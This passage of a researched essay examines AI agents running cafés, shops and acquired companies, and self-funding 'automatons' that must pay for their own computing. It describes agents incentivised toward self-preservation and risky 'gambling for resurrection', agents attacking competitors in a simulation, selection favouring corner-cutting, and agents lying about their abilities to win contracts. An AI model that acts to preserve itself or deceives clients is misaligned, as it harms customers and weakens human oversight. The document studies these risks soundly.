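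Andon Labs may benefit from the shop's publicity even if the shop loses money. In *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, Barmann (2026) saw no clear purpose for the shop except marketing the company, and admitted that his writing about it helped with that. In September the company announced Pion, an agent platform on which other people can run their own businesses. If the shop brings in customers for Pion, it could be worth its losses to Andon Labs, but the shop's sales wouldn't include that value. Another shop that copied Luna's methods couldn't expect the same attention. Luna made a similar point after 13 days of trading, writing that "the novelty brings people in once" in a post archived as Andon Labs' *On Running a Real Business*.

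The café has lost most of that novelty. Early on, 50 to 80 people came each day, according to Qahwa World's *Two Weeks Into the AI-Run Cafe Experiment* (2026). The café took in over $4,000 in its first 14 days, according to Andon Labs figures reported by PYMNTS. Mona had also charged a customer $952 for 300 coffees to give away, and a start-up $317 to name a pastry after the company for three months. The two deals were worth $1,269, equal to almost a third of the revenue from those 14 days. A café in the news can find customers for such deals more easily than an ordinary café can.

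By November, the café recorded fewer than 10 purchases on most days, and Mona's token costs equalled or exceeded revenue on many days (Tuutti, 2026, *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit*). Nine customers spending 100 kronor each would bring in 900 kronor, or about $84. If the model costs that much to run for the day, nothing is left for coffee beans, wages or rent, so the café would lose money even if Mona made no more mistakes.

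Mona, the AI agent running a café in Stockholm, has made many ordering mistakes. It ordered 120 eggs although the café had no stove. When the staff pointed this out, it suggested using a high-speed oven, in which the eggs would probably have exploded. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes this from Andon Labs' account, along with an order of 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. Mona also bought 3,000 rubber gloves and 6,000 napkins. On some days there was too much bread, and on others Mona ordered it too late and the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. An Andon Labs employee cited in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) thinks Mona forgets old orders when they drop out of its context window. An agent that can see a complete stock record should make fewer of these errors, as Claudius did.

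Changing the model didn't solve the problem. Andon Labs replaced Google's Gemini with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to compare how they managed, and a barista found the new Mona much more likely to check every box of supplies. But when a reporter visited for Nextgov/FCW's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026), most of the menu was unavailable and Mona hadn't ordered any cinnamon buns. It had also arranged a delivery for 5 a.m. on a Sunday without giving the driver a way to get in.

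The café's finances are as unclear as the shop's. In May the Associated Press (2026) reported that less than $5,000 remained from a budget of a little over $21,000, but the café's own screen showed a starting sum of 300,000 kronor, about $28,000. Much of the early spending went on setting up, so it is weak evidence of whether the café can cover its running costs. In June, with 18,486 kronor left, the café lost 715 kronor in one morning. Had it lost that much every day, the money would have run out in 26 days. The café was still open in November, so either its losses shrank sharply just as its customers disappeared, or somebody put in more money. The second explanation seems much more likely.

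Mona applied for the permits, but an AI agent has no legal personality under Swedish law and cannot hold a licence or a bank account. Dagens PS's *Stockholms-fiket som drivs av AI-Mona* names Andon Labs as the café's operator, so Andon Labs or a company it controls presumably holds the permits and the account. A supplier with an unpaid bill, or a customer with food poisoning, would have to claim from that company. Fortune (2026) quotes Andon Labs' promise, qualified with "For now", that no San Francisco employee's livelihood depends "on an AI's judgment alone".

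### Buying a company for an agent to run

A new shop can fail because of its location or because nobody wants what it sells. Giving an agent a company that already has customers avoids part of this problem and provides a record of sales from before the agent took over. The start-up Skyfall AI announced in July 2026 that it was looking to buy a small software business and turn it into a fully autonomous company. Its founders previously created Maluuba, an AI laboratory that Microsoft bought in 2017.

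According to Clubic, Skyfall would spend up to $1 million, put an AI in charge of pricing, marketing, customer support, finance and operations, and try to double revenue in six months while gradually reducing human involvement. The company had practised on *RollerCoaster Tycoon*, a computer game about managing an amusement park. It had also built a test called Morpheus, in which models such as GPT-5.5 performed well in a stable business but worse once a competitor launched a product or customers changed their behaviour. To address this, Skyfall proposes a second kind of model that predicts how a decision, such as a price rise, will affect the whole company over time.

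Less than four months later, by 9 November, Skyfall had bought three businesses and was running them with a system called Steve. Stanciuc (2026), in *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired*, reports that monthly revenue at one had grown by 127.7%, while revenue at another was still 3% below its level at purchase.

| | Skyfall's acquired businesses |
|---|---|
| Capital | Up to $1 million planned for one purchase; three completed |
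| Duration | Less than four months by 9 November 2026 |
| Profit or loss | Revenue up 127.7% at one business and down 3% at another; no profit figure |
| Human help | An owner sets the direction and makes critical decisions |
| Who would absorb a failure | Skyfall and its investors |

The first business beat its revenue target early, but an agent can increase revenue while losing money. Suppose a software company takes in $20,000 a month. Growth of 127.7% adds $25,540 a month, which is an excellent result if the agent achieved it by improving the product. If the agent instead spent an extra $30,000 a month on advertising, the company is $4,460 a month worse off, unless the new customers stay long enough to repay the cost.

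It is also hard to tell how much of the growth came from Steve. Small companies can grow quickly from a low base, and a buyer can look for ones whose previous owners neglected marketing or charged too little. A competent human manager might have done equally well with the same company and budget. With three businesses, there is a fair chance that one would do well whoever managed it, so the second company's result matters as much as the first's.

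Skyfall AI calls Steve autonomous, but its announcement says that a human owner sets the direction and makes business-critical decisions. The company published the results on the day it introduced Steve and a $2 million programme for start-ups, so it had a commercial reason to present them well. The sales figures are still the most encouraging from any of these trials. Selling software suits an agent better than selling coffee, because software needs no deliveries and the agent can reach every part of the business through a computer.

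### Starting with $100

Some people have tried the same idea with almost no capital. Running Unattended's *A business with nobody at the desk* is the public log of an agent called Tally, which has $100 and 60 days to reach $10,000 in revenue. A human owner opened the accounts, gave it a prepaid card and let it choose a product. Tally runs a few times a day and carries information between sessions only in text files. Its rules forbid spam, fake reviews and pretending to be a person.

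Tally chose to sell a $39 guide to running an agent like itself. It would need 257 sales to reach $10,000. By the end of the second day, Tally had received 24 visitors and made no sales. If 24 people came every day for 60 days, more than one in six would have to buy the guide, a far higher share than most online shops could expect. Tally had also found another AI selling similar kits, which still listed no revenue on its website after about 200 days. Two days are too few to judge the business. But the guide's main selling point is that an AI wrote it while running a business, and that business has nothing else to sell, a weakness that more time won't fix.

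The card limits what the owner can lose directly. Tally's emergency stop is a file that works only if the agent obeys it, and according to the log, the limits that actually constrain the agent are the card and its restricted access to accounts. But the $100 doesn't seem to include the cost of the model. Tally recorded spending of $0 after several sessions, so somebody else must have been paying for them.

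Another self-reported trial, samiopenlife's *79 Days, $2,370 Spent, $50 Earned*, does include that cost. In it, an agent with an energy budget of $30 a day describes its first 79 days of looking for work.

| | Running Unattended | samiopenlife |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | $100 | $30 a day |
| Duration | 60 days planned | 79 days |
| Profit or loss | No revenue by day 2 | Loss of about $2,320 |
| Human help | Opened the accounts and supplied the card | One client, who paid for a bot |
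| Who would absorb a failure | The owner | Whoever funds the daily budget |

The $50 came from a single job in the second week. To cover its budget, the agent would have needed another job like it every 40 hours.

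## Agents that must earn the money to keep running

As long as somebody pays that agent's $30 a day, it can keep looking for work however little it earns. A few developers have withdrawn this support. They give an agent some starting money, charge it for the computing it uses, and let it stop when it can't pay.

The best-known example is Conway Research's *Automaton*, open-source software that the Canadian engineer Sigil Wen announced in February 2026. Banyan Hill's *The Internet Is Being Rebuilt for Machines* quotes a claim on the project's website that the first automaton was already running and earning. Wen's project also operates Conway Cloud, which rents computing to these agents.

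### How an automaton pays its bills

A person starts an automaton by giving it a name and its first instructions. The agent creates a cryptocurrency wallet, an account that anyone with its secret digital key can spend from. No bank checks who holds the key, so a program can hold it. The agent then repeatedly reads its balance and history, decides what to do, acts and looks at the result. It can write programs, run a website or use other online services.

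The agent pays in stablecoins, cryptocurrencies designed to keep a constant value, usually one dollar. If it kept its money in bitcoin, an overnight fall in its price could leave the agent unable to pay for the next day's computing.

The payments go through x402, a protocol named after the old and little-used web status code "402 Payment Required". When the agent requests something from a server, such as an hour of computing, the server returns the code and a price. The agent repeats the request with a signed payment from its wallet, and the server checks the payment and delivers. Neither side needs an account with the other, and the agent can charge its own customers in the same way. People keep some control over the money because the company that issues USDC, a widely used stablecoin, can freeze the coins in a wallet.

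Very little of Automaton was new. Christopher (2026) points out in *Autonomy vs. Guardrails* that wallets for agents, x402 and agents that wake themselves on a schedule already existed. Automaton combined them with the rule that an agent must pay to keep running.

An automaton spends less as its balance falls. With plenty of money, it uses the most capable models and wakes often. When money runs low, it switches to a cheaper model, wakes less often and drops nonessential tasks. Close to zero, it does almost nothing except look for revenue, and it stops when the balance reaches zero.

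Cutting spending helps an agent survive only if its revenue falls by less than it saves. Suppose an agent has $20, spends $5 a day and earns $4. It will run out of money in 20 days. Switching to a cheaper model cuts its spending to $2 a day, so it makes a profit if it still earns more than that. But if customers dislike the weaker model's work and pay only 50 cents a day for it, the agent loses $1.50 a day and runs out in about 13 days.

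A successful automaton can rent another machine, put money into a new wallet, write instructions and start a copy, which then has to earn enough to cover its own costs.

The arrangement of the wallets determines who receives any profit. In *Self-Sovereign Agent*, Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe one arrangement in which all the copies share a wallet with the developer, who can withdraw the money and is the residual claimant. In another, each copy has a private wallet and sends the developer part of any surplus, like a tax. If each copy keeps everything it earns, it is close to an ownerless business. Qu and colleagues expect the arrangements that pay the developer to appear first, because developers profit from them. Automaton is nearer to the last arrangement, because each copy has its own wallet, but a creator who runs the software on their own computer could presumably find the key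 and take the money.

### Customers, speculators and donors

To support itself, an agent must earn at least as much as it spends on its model, tools, servers, transaction fees and failed attempts. Qu and colleagues acknowledge that there is little evidence of agents doing this for long. They cite an owner's report of an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. They also cite a model developer's estimate that running an agent costs about $1 an hour, or $168 a week. An agent with those earnings and costs would make a small profit. But the two figures are for different systems and come from interested parties, and 2,000 posts in a week may be little better than spam.

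It also matters who pays the agent and why. Spore.fun, a forerunner of Automaton, financed its agents through speculation. The developer Marvin Tong and the computing company Phala Network launched it in December 2024, and *Spore in the Wild* (Hu and Rong, 2025) followed it for several months. Each agent issued a meme coin, a cryptocurrency that people trade mostly for fun or in the hope of a quick profit. The agent promoted its coin on the social network X and paid for its computing from the proceeds. It could create offspring if the coin reached a market value of $500,000, and was supposed to shut itself down if the coin didn't reach that value within a set period, such as 14 days.

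That threshold is easier to meet than it sounds. A coin's market value is its latest price multiplied by the number of coins in existence. If an agent creates a billion coins and somebody pays $50 for 100,000 of them, the price is $0.0005 and the market value is $500,000, although the agent has received only $50. If all the holders tried to sell, the price would collapse.

The original Spore.fun agent had 13 descendants over four generations. All 13 had stopped running by 18 May 2025, less than five months after the original agent's coin appeared. The original was still running, with $114,072 in its wallet and a coin valued at $1.1 million. The money could pay for a lot of computing, but it apparently came from the coin rather than from selling anything useful.

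The agents also needed more human help than the project's rules suggested. Automated traders known as snipers bought new coins the moment they appeared, which left little for ordinary buyers and wiped out one generation of agents. The developers then spread the money across seven possible launches. After legitimate buyers complained, the developers changed the procedure again so that an agent could abandon a launch that looked suspicious. The agents didn't pay for this engineering work, just as an agent doesn't pay for the hours a founder spends correcting its orders.

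An earlier agent, Truth Terminal, had shown how much money publicity could bring. Hu and Rong report that it persuaded the investor Marc Andreessen to give it $50,000 in bitcoin, and that its associated meme coin peaked at a value of $1 billion. According to Qu and colleagues, most agents with their own wallets have relied on a single source of income, typically a meme coin. This income is a poor measure of how useful an agent is, because people who buy a meme coin usually hope to resell it at a higher price. The income also dries up when the coin stops attracting new buyers.

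Other agents have asked for support. One emailed the philosopher Toby Ord to ask whether he would help pay to keep it running, according to Entrepreneur's *Researchers Studying AI Consciousness Are Getting Strange Emails*.

There is no good independent evidence that any automaton has supported itself by selling its work. Soon after the launch, Christopher wrote that nobody had yet verified whether Conway Cloud worked at a meaningful scale. Tiphis's *Surviving as an AI Agent* gives an unverified account by an agent called Fortune Cat, which had been running on Conway Cloud for more than 230 hours. It had started 371 short-lived worker agents, all of which had stopped, and it had $7.61 left, which would last about three days if it spent 10 cents an hour. The article recommends several ways of earning money but gives no earnings figures, and it ends with a request for tips.

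An automaton could survive for a long time without supporting itself, because its creator can add money to its balance with a single command. Wen also bought extra servers for Conway Cloud himself. One would need a record of every deposit as well as every sale to tell whether an agent supports itself.

*OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026) is the most informative test. It ran six agents for about twelve weeks, including sami, the agent that spent its first 79 days looking for work. The agents started with a fixed balance of $600, and none earned enough to keep running. From 9 May the researchers gave them an allowance of $15 a day. People also opened accounts for the agents, repaired faults and added tools, often at the agents' request.

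On day 85, a stranger paid $5 for sami's book of essays, enough to keep sami running for eight hours at $15 a day. The researchers call this the first income any agent earned on its own, so they apparently don't count the $50 job in sami's log. The log also gives a daily budget twice the researchers' figure. Neither difference changes the result, and the researchers had no obvious reason to make it look worse.

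| | How long it ran | Income from customers | Income from speculation | Human support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Spore.fun agent | Still running after almost five months | None reported | $114,072 left in its wallet | Developers redesigned the coin launches |
| Its 13 descendants | All stopped by May 2025 | None reported | Varied with the coin | The same developers |
| Fortune Cat | At least 230 hours | No figure given | None reported | Servers bought by Conway's founder |
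| Six OpenLife agents | About twelve weeks, still running | $5 from one book | None reported | Allowance, accounts and repairs |

The OpenLife agents caused some of their own difficulties. In its diary, sami wrote that it had woken every five minutes, found nothing to do and gone back to sleep, which used up 85% of its budget. Other difficulties came from systems built for people. Without a bank account or identity document, sami couldn't register on freelance sites under its own name. Phone checks and tests designed to keep out bots also caused trouble. Masumori and colleagues also found that a model able to solve a problem it was given was much worse at finding problems worth solving, so an agent that can build a website may be unable to find a client who needs one.

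This may be why sami decided to sell accounts of its own life. Fortune Cat similarly wrote about surviving, and Tally wrote its guide. The market for such stories can't support many agents.

Charging an agent for running is much easier than making it earn the money. *Internalising the Identity Primitive* (2026), for example, describes an agent on a public blockchain that has to pay for every cycle it runs and can't continue if its account falls too low. Its designers have left the problem of how it would earn money for later work.

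### The arithmetic of ruin

An agent can make a profit on average and still run out of money if its bad days come early. The risk depends on its balance, its average daily profit and how much that profit varies. Call these B, m and s, where s is the standard deviation, a measure of the typical distance from the average. If m is above zero and the balance changes through many small, independent gains and losses, the chance of ever reaching zero is approximately

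exp(−2mB/s²)

where exp means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power in brackets. With a balance of $100, an average profit of $1 a day and a standard deviation of $10, the exponent is −2 and the chance of ruin is 13.5%.

The chance of ruin falls exponentially as the balance grows because an agent with $100 must lose $50 twice to run out. Each loss has a 37% chance, so the chance of both is about 13.5%. Doubling the balance therefore squares the chance of ruin.

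| Balance | Average daily profit | Standard deviation | Chance of ruin |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | $1 | $10 | 37% |
| $100 | $1 | $10 | 13.5% |
| $100 | $2 | $10 | 2% |
| $100 | $1 | $20 | 61% |
| $200 | $1 | $10 | 2% |

Steady customers can matter as much as high profits. If the daily swings in profit double from $10 to $20, the agent with $100 becomes more likely to fail than to survive, although its average profit hasn't changed.

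An agent that only breaks even on average is certain to run out of money eventually, but it can take a long time. With $100 and daily swings of $10, it has about a 40% chance of still running after a year and a 13% chance after ten years. If developers started a thousand agents like this, they could point to about 400 that had supported themselves for a year, even though none had a profitable business.

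The formula also assumes that the agent keeps all its profits. If it sends everything above $100 to its owner, or spends it on copies of itself, it never builds a larger reserve and will eventually run out of money, even if it makes a profit on average. The formula doesn't account for sudden changes in the business either. The Spore.fun agents depended on X for publicity, so a ban from X could have suddenly made a profitable agent lose money.

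Copying an agent does not necessarily reduce the risk of ruin. Suppose the agent with $100 divides its money equally between two copies, and each copy can still earn $1 a day. Each now has a 37% chance of ruin. If their luck is independent, the chance that both fail is 13.5%, the same as before, and together they earn twice as much. But if the same events affect both equally, the chance that both fail is 37%.

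Two copies of one model that sell the same product through the same website are likely to have similar luck, and they may also compete for customers. If competition cuts each copy's average earnings to 50 cents a day and the swings stay the same size, each copy's chance of ruin rises to 61%. The chance that both fail is then 37%, even if their luck is independent.

An agent that copies itself without earning revenue runs out of money faster. *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money* (Dogariu and Pouwelse, 2026) simulated a fleet of servers that pay their own rent in bitcoin. The servers shared free videos and followed simple rules, without a language model. By default, a server could start another only if it would still have enough money for 90 days, and it then gave the new server 40% of its remaining bitcoin. Starting with €10,000 and no income, the fleet grew to 33 servers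 and ran out of money on day 153. With simulated income, between 40 and 80 servers were running at any time over 510 days, although 190 servers failed. The simulation shows that the copying and payment system can work, but it doesn't show that real users would provide the income.

### Why a hard stop rewards bad bets

Suppose an agent has $5 and owes $10 tomorrow, and it will stop for good if it can't pay. It can take a safe job that pays $2, or it can make a bet that has a 20% chance of turning its $5 into $15 and otherwise loses everything. The safe job leaves it with $7, so it will certainly stop. The bet leaves it with an average of only $3, less than it started with, but gives it a 20% chance of being able to pay. If the agent cares only about continuing to run, it will bet.

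The creditor would prefer the safe job, which would let it recover $7, to the bet, which gives it a 20% chance of $10, or $2 on average. If the $10 is an advance payment for tomorrow's computing, the provider has lent nothing, so it loses nothing. The bet then wastes money that the agent's creator, or anyone the agent had harmed, might have recovered.

Economists call it gambling for resurrection when nearly insolvent firms take big risks in the hope of recovering. Many American savings and loan associations, which mostly made home loans, became insolvent in the early 1980s after interest rates rose. Regulators let many of them stay open, and federal insurance gave depositors little reason to withdraw their money. Some expanded into riskier loans, such as those for speculative property development. The clean-up cost taxpayers about $124 billion, though fraud and falling property prices also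 contributed.

Not every firm in trouble gambles. The economist Assaf Eisdorfer found in 2008 that distressed American companies tended to invest more when uncertainty rose, which fits the theory that troubled firms take more risk. But Joshua Rauh found in 2009 that companies with weak credit ratings and underfunded pension plans held safer pension investments than stronger companies did. A firm that expects to recover has reason to be cautious, because it has future profits to protect and its managers may fear for their reputations.

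A hard stop gives an agent a stronger reason to gamble than limited liability gives an owner. The owner of an insolvent firm gambles for the profit left after paying the debt. The agent in the example would accept a 20% chance of exactly $10, even if that left no profit, because $10 tomorrow is enough for it and $9.99 is as bad as nothing.

This assumes that the agent acts to keep itself running, which depends partly on its instructions. The software on which OpenLife is based included an instruction not to pursue self-preservation. Masumori and colleagues removed it and told the agents that they were artificial life. The agents then started much more activity on their own, but the researchers also made other changes and can't separate the effects.

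As their budgets fell, the OpenLife agents tried new kinds of work and other websites. The researchers saw no attempt to seize resources or escape control. This is only mildly reassuring, because people could halt the agents at any time and the allowance kept them from facing a permanent stop. In an earlier simulation by two of the same researchers, language-model agents short of resources sometimes attacked competitors instead of doing their assigned tasks.

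Designers can remove much of the incentive to gamble. In the example, if the agent could repeat the $2 job each day and had no other costs, a creditor that waited two extra days would receive the full $10. Bankruptcy courts can give a struggling company time for the same reason. An agent is easier to save than a company because storing its files costs very little. If the provider suspended the agent and let it restart when somebody paid, the $7 left after the safe job would still be useful.

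In Dogariu and Pouwelse's system, a server with less than two days of funding instead sends all its bitcoin to the richest server in the fleet and goes on sharing videos until its lease ends. Gambling would only reduce what it could pass on. This works because the rules favour the fleet over the individual server, and an agent that prioritised its own survival might not follow them.

### Whether paying its way makes an agent useful

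Supporters of self-funding argue that it tests whether anyone values an agent's work. An agent can do well on a benchmark without doing anything people want, but payment is evidence that a customer wants the result. Conway Research says the only path to survival is "honest work that others voluntarily pay for." Self-funding also saves the owner money. Christopher notes that an agent left running overnight can run up an unexpectedly large bill. An agent with a limited balance has a reason to avoid this, and Fortune Cat claims that smaller models cut its model costs by about 90%.

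Revenue isn't a reliable measure of usefulness. A successful scam would keep an agent running, while an agent that fixed free software for thousands of users might not earn enough to survive. Qu and colleagues warn that an agent seeking steady revenue may discover that illegal work pays better than legal work, even if its developer never intended this. The agent could then keep improving its methods, which ordinary malware can't do.

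Automaton's rules are meant to prevent this. They forbid an agent from harming or deceiving people, and they require it to stop running if the only alternative is to cause harm. The agent can change much of its own code but not the rules, and each copy inherits them.

COAI Research's *When AI Earns Its Own Existence* argues that written rules are least reliable when an agent is about to run out of money. Words such as "harm" and "deceive" require judgement, and an agent short of money has a reason to interpret them in its own favour. COAI therefore recommends outside monitoring, limits on what agents can do, and human approval for irreversible actions. It accepts that current versions of these agents probably can't cause serious harm. Its argument is based on the agents' incentives and on tests of other AI systems, because there is little evidence of how these agents behave when they are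 almost out of money.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, also objected. His reply to Wen began "Bro, this is wrong", according to EtherWorld's *Vitalik Pushes Back on “Sovereign AI” as Web4 Essay Sparks Debate*. Christopher reports that Buterin was concerned that such agents lengthen the feedback loop between people and AI. Somebody who pays an agent's bill every month has a reason to check what it has been doing, but may not look until something goes wrong if the agent pays the bill itself. The software developer Nader Dabit replied that many advances in cryptocurrency began as strange experiments whose value nobody understood at first. Christopher agrees that people should run these experiments, but in controlled settings.

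Supporters can also argue that competition will protect people, because customers will abandon agents that harm them. COAI Research answers that this works only while the customers are people. Agents that sold mainly to other agents could earn plenty of money without doing anything people valued. In the trials so far, nearly all the money came from people, including the stranger who bought sami's book, the traders who bought Spore.fun's coins and the researchers who paid the allowance. COAI's objection therefore applies more to a possible future economy than to the present one. But the people who bought the coins weren't judging whether the agents did useful work, so even sales to people may be a poor test of an agent's usefulness.

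An owner can learn most of what self-funding reveals without making the agent's survival depend on its balance. The founder of the candle shop could charge the agent's computing to the shop's accounts, review them each month and close the shop if it kept losing money. The founder could also forgive one bad month and refuse profits from a scam. This takes some of the founder's time, which self-funding is supposed to save.

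## What survives when unprofitable agents are replaced

A founder who closes a candle shop because its agent keeps losing money may open another shop, and would probably run it with a copy of an agent that makes money elsewhere. If thousands of founders do this, the mix of agents running candle shops will change even if no agent learns anything. This is market selection, in which profitable businesses grow and unprofitable ones disappear, whether or not anyone understands why the survivors succeed.

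A small difference in survival rates is enough to make a rare behavior common. Imagine 1,000 candle shops. In 900 of them the agent treats customers carefully, and in the other 100 it cuts corners, for example by ignoring requests for refunds. Each year 10% of the careful shops close, but only 5% of the corner-cutting ones do, and new founders fill the gaps by copying surviving shops at random. After one year, 95 of the 905 survivors cut corners, so their share has risen only from 10% to 10.5%. After 41 years, their share passes half. If the same rates applied monthly, this would take less than three and a half years.

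### Whether survivors maximise profit

The economist Armen Alchian argued in 1950 that a firm in an uncertain world can't simply choose the action with the highest profit, because each action could lead to many outcomes. Economists can still make predictions, because firms that keep making losses close. Alchian imagined thousands of travellers who leave Chicago on roads they pick at random, when only one road has petrol stations. Before long, the only people still driving are on that road, and they may look wise even though they were just lucky. If the petrol stations moved to another road, the traffic would move too, although no driver had changed course.

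In Alchian's account, survivors need to make a profit, but not the largest possible one. In 1953, Milton Friedman made the stronger claim that economists can treat firms as if they maximised profit, because a firm that behaves very differently loses money and can continue only if somebody puts in money from outside. He compared firms to the leaves on a tree, which grow roughly where they would if each leaf were seeking the most sunlight, although leaves don't plan. Economists have made a similar argument about investors, who lose wealth when they predict badly.

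Nobody can be sure what an AI agent is optimising, but if Friedman is right, this may not matter much, because competition would remove the agents that pursued anything other than profit.

Sidney Winter objected in 1964 that selection has this effect only under demanding conditions. A profitable firm must keep doing what made it profitable, and it must expand or have imitators. In the candle example, if new founders tossed a coin to choose between a careful and a corner-cutting agent, the corner-cutters would level off at two-thirds of the shops and never take over. Selection can also favour only behaviour that some firm has already tried. It tests that behaviour only in situations that occur, so an agent that sets good prices in ordinary months may survive for years and then ruin the shop the first time the price of wax doubles.

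Winter developed these objections with Richard Nelson in their 1982 book, *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change*. In their account, firms mostly follow routines, such as a habitual way of setting prices, and look for new ones mainly when profits disappoint. Routines play the role that genes play in biology. But technology, prices and rivals' routines change during selection, so selection may never finish. Corner-cutting could easily become unprofitable within those 41 years.

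AI agents meet one of Winter's conditions unusually well. A restaurant that wants to copy a successful rival has to guess what the rival's manager does, but an agent's owner can copy its instructions exactly and at almost no cost.

### Twenty agents selling arithmetic

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) tested whether selection alone could change how agents behave. Each run began with 20 agents that sold answers to arithmetic problems. All used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompt, the standing instructions a model reads before a task. In each of 25 rounds, every agent received the same problem, such as (60,494 × 65,125) − (15,306 × 43,936), with new numbers each time. Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong.

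The experimenters set up two markets. In one, an agent paid a fine of 500 for each wrong answer and nothing for computing. In the other, it paid 1 unit for each token it wrote and nothing for mistakes. The experimenters removed an agent as bankrupt when its balance fell below zero. To replace it, they picked one of the five most profitable survivors at random and had Claude write a variation of that agent's prompt. The new agent also started with 1,000.

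The agents had no information about how the market paid them or whether their answers were right, and no memory of earlier rounds. The model that rewrote the prompts had no information about the payment rules either. Any improvement therefore had to come from which prompts the experimenters copied, much as the traffic pattern in Alchian's example came from the location of the petrol.

Rewriting might change the prompts in a particular direction even without selection. To check for this, the team added a neutral condition without money, in which they removed two agents at random each round and replaced them with rewritten copies of other agents, also chosen at random. They ran each condition ten times, and the table gives the averages.

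| | Fine for errors | Charge for tokens | No selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, first to last round | 37% to 94% | 37% to 10% | 38% to 67% |
| Tokens per answer, first to last round | 312 to 443 | 309 to 160 | 310 to 383 |
| Agents removed per round | 0.74 | 1.99 | 2 |
| Original agents with descendants at the end, out of 20 | 5.1 | 1.3 | 6.7 |
| Share of final agents in the largest family | 47% | 93% | 32% |

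In the market with fines, the surviving prompts told the model to work step by step and double-check its calculations. In the market that charged for tokens, one surviving prompt told it that "Silence is mandatory". Language models do better at long multiplication when they write out the steps, so selecting for short answers also selected for wrong ones, even though no rule in that market penalised accuracy.

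In the neutral condition, accuracy rose by 29 percentage points without any selection. With only ten runs, the rise could be chance, but rewriting may also tend to make prompts more elaborate. If so, rewriting could account for about half of the improvement in the market with fines, which weakens the evidence that selection caused it. The fall in accuracy in the other market is stronger evidence of selection, because it went against this tendency.

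Most of the original agents left no descendants. Chance alone ends many family lines, as it does with surnames, but the charge for tokens ended far more. In eight of the ten runs with the charge, every final agent descended from one original agent. A population like this may adapt poorly if conditions change. If customers began to refuse wrong answers, agents whose instructions told them not to show their work would have to regain that ability through chance rewrites of their instructions.

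### Better than the others, but still losing money

In the market with fines, a right answer earned 100 and a wrong one lost 400 after the fee. An agent needed four right answers to make up for each mistake, so it broke even at 80% accuracy. The average original agent, with 37% accuracy, lost about 215 a round and was likely to be bankrupt by the fifth round. By the last round, the average agent was making a profit of 70 a round.

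In the other market, an agent broke even at 100 tokens per answer. The original agents averaged 309 tokens and lost 209 a round. After 25 rounds of selection, the average was 160 tokens, and the average agent still lost 60 a round. Some agents may have written fewer than 100 tokens and made a profit, but the average agent would still go bankrupt, in 17 rounds instead of five.

Selection favoured these agents because they lost less money than the rest. The experimenters copied the five best survivors even if all five were losing money, and an agent that lost money slowly remained available to copy for longer.

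The population continued only because money came in from outside. About two agents went bankrupt each round, and each replacement brought 1,000 units, so roughly 2,000 units of new money entered each round. By the end, the population was losing about 1,200 a round. Friedman had said that a loss-making firm would need such support, and here the rules supplied it automatically. Investors could provide the same support in a real market for as long as they were willing to open new shops. Selection would then reduce the shops' losses without necessarily making any of them viable. A longer experiment might have brought the average below 100 tokens, so the result doesn't rule out an eventual profit.

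The agents also became less efficient at producing correct answers. At first they wrote about 835 tokens per correct answer. By the end they wrote about 1,600, because nine in ten answers were wrong. In the market with fines, agents wrote more per answer but only about 470 tokens per correct answer.

The collapse in accuracy depended on customers continuing to pay for a calculator that was wrong nine times in ten. That assumption is unrealistic for arithmetic, because anyone can check a multiplication. It is more plausible for market research or legal advice, where a customer may not discover a mistake for years.

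Customers who check quality can still leave the best seller with too little business. Kim, Salemi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Agents under Simulated AI Marketplace Dynamics*, simulated ten users who put factual questions to competing AI models and moved towards those that answered correctly. The most accurate model, Qwen3, received 58% of the questions in the second half of the simulation when it had been there from the start, but only 36% when it arrived halfway through. With so few users, the exact shares don't mean much, but the gap shows how a late arrival can be at a disadvantage even when customers judge quality correctly.

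Pilgrim and colleagues used one model and one kind of problem, and adjusted some settings after a pilot. Their agents never traded, negotiated or competed for a particular customer. The experiment therefore shows that market selection can change agents' behaviour in ways nobody paid for, but not how quickly or how often this would happen among real businesses.

### Winning work with low prices or false claims

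*When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar, 2026) simulates a freelance platform called AI-Work, where agents compete for customers. In each of 100 rounds, an agent either bids for some of the 16 available jobs or spends the round training a skill. The platform ranks bids by price and by the agent's public rating, with somewhat more weight on the rating. An agent can do up to three jobs at once. In the main version, the client pays the agreed price however good the work is, but poor work lowers the agent's rating, which makes later jobs harder to win.

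Eight language models and two simple fixed strategies competed for jobs. GPT-OSS-120B did best, with 15% of the market. It rarely trained, and its winning bids averaged 55% of the client's budget. Gemini 2.5 Flash trained in 13% of rounds and had almost the same rating as GPT-OSS-120B, but took only 11% of the market. Llama 4 Maverick never trained and bid high, and it did worse than both fixed strategies.

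The platform's rules affected which behaviour was profitable. When Chiu and colleagues let agents see the previous round's winning prices, the agents undercut each other and winning bids fell from 71% to 61% of the client's budget, although agents in other simulated markets have kept prices high together. When clients paid according to the quality of the work, a measure of how much they benefited rose from 0.31 to 0.66. Agents also tended to train more, but this depended on how the platform calculated ratings.

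When agents can do several jobs at once, a few agents can end up with a large share of the work. Chiu and colleagues measured this concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and approaches 1 when one participant has everything. Among 100 agents that made random choices, the coefficient was 0.70 with one type of job. It was 0.24 with 64 types, because different agents could build reputations in different specialities.

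No agent in AI-Work goes bankrupt or is copied, but one test shows how much variation selection could act on. Chiu and colleagues prompted some agents to assess their own position, study their rivals and plan ahead. These agents won 14.3% of the market, against 9.7% for agents with a standard prompt to reason step by step, although all of them used GPT-5. A real owner could copy the better prompt into every shop on the same day.

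A bidder can also win work by lying about its abilities. Ying, Dai and colleagues (*Evolving Deception*, 2026) had pairs of agents compete for 50 contracts in fields from technology consulting to retail. Each agent had a private description of its true abilities, costs and deadlines. GPT-4o played the client and chose a winner based only on the agents' statements. It also acted as an auditor, with access to the private descriptions, and counted the false claims. An agent could then review what had happened and rewrite its instructions.

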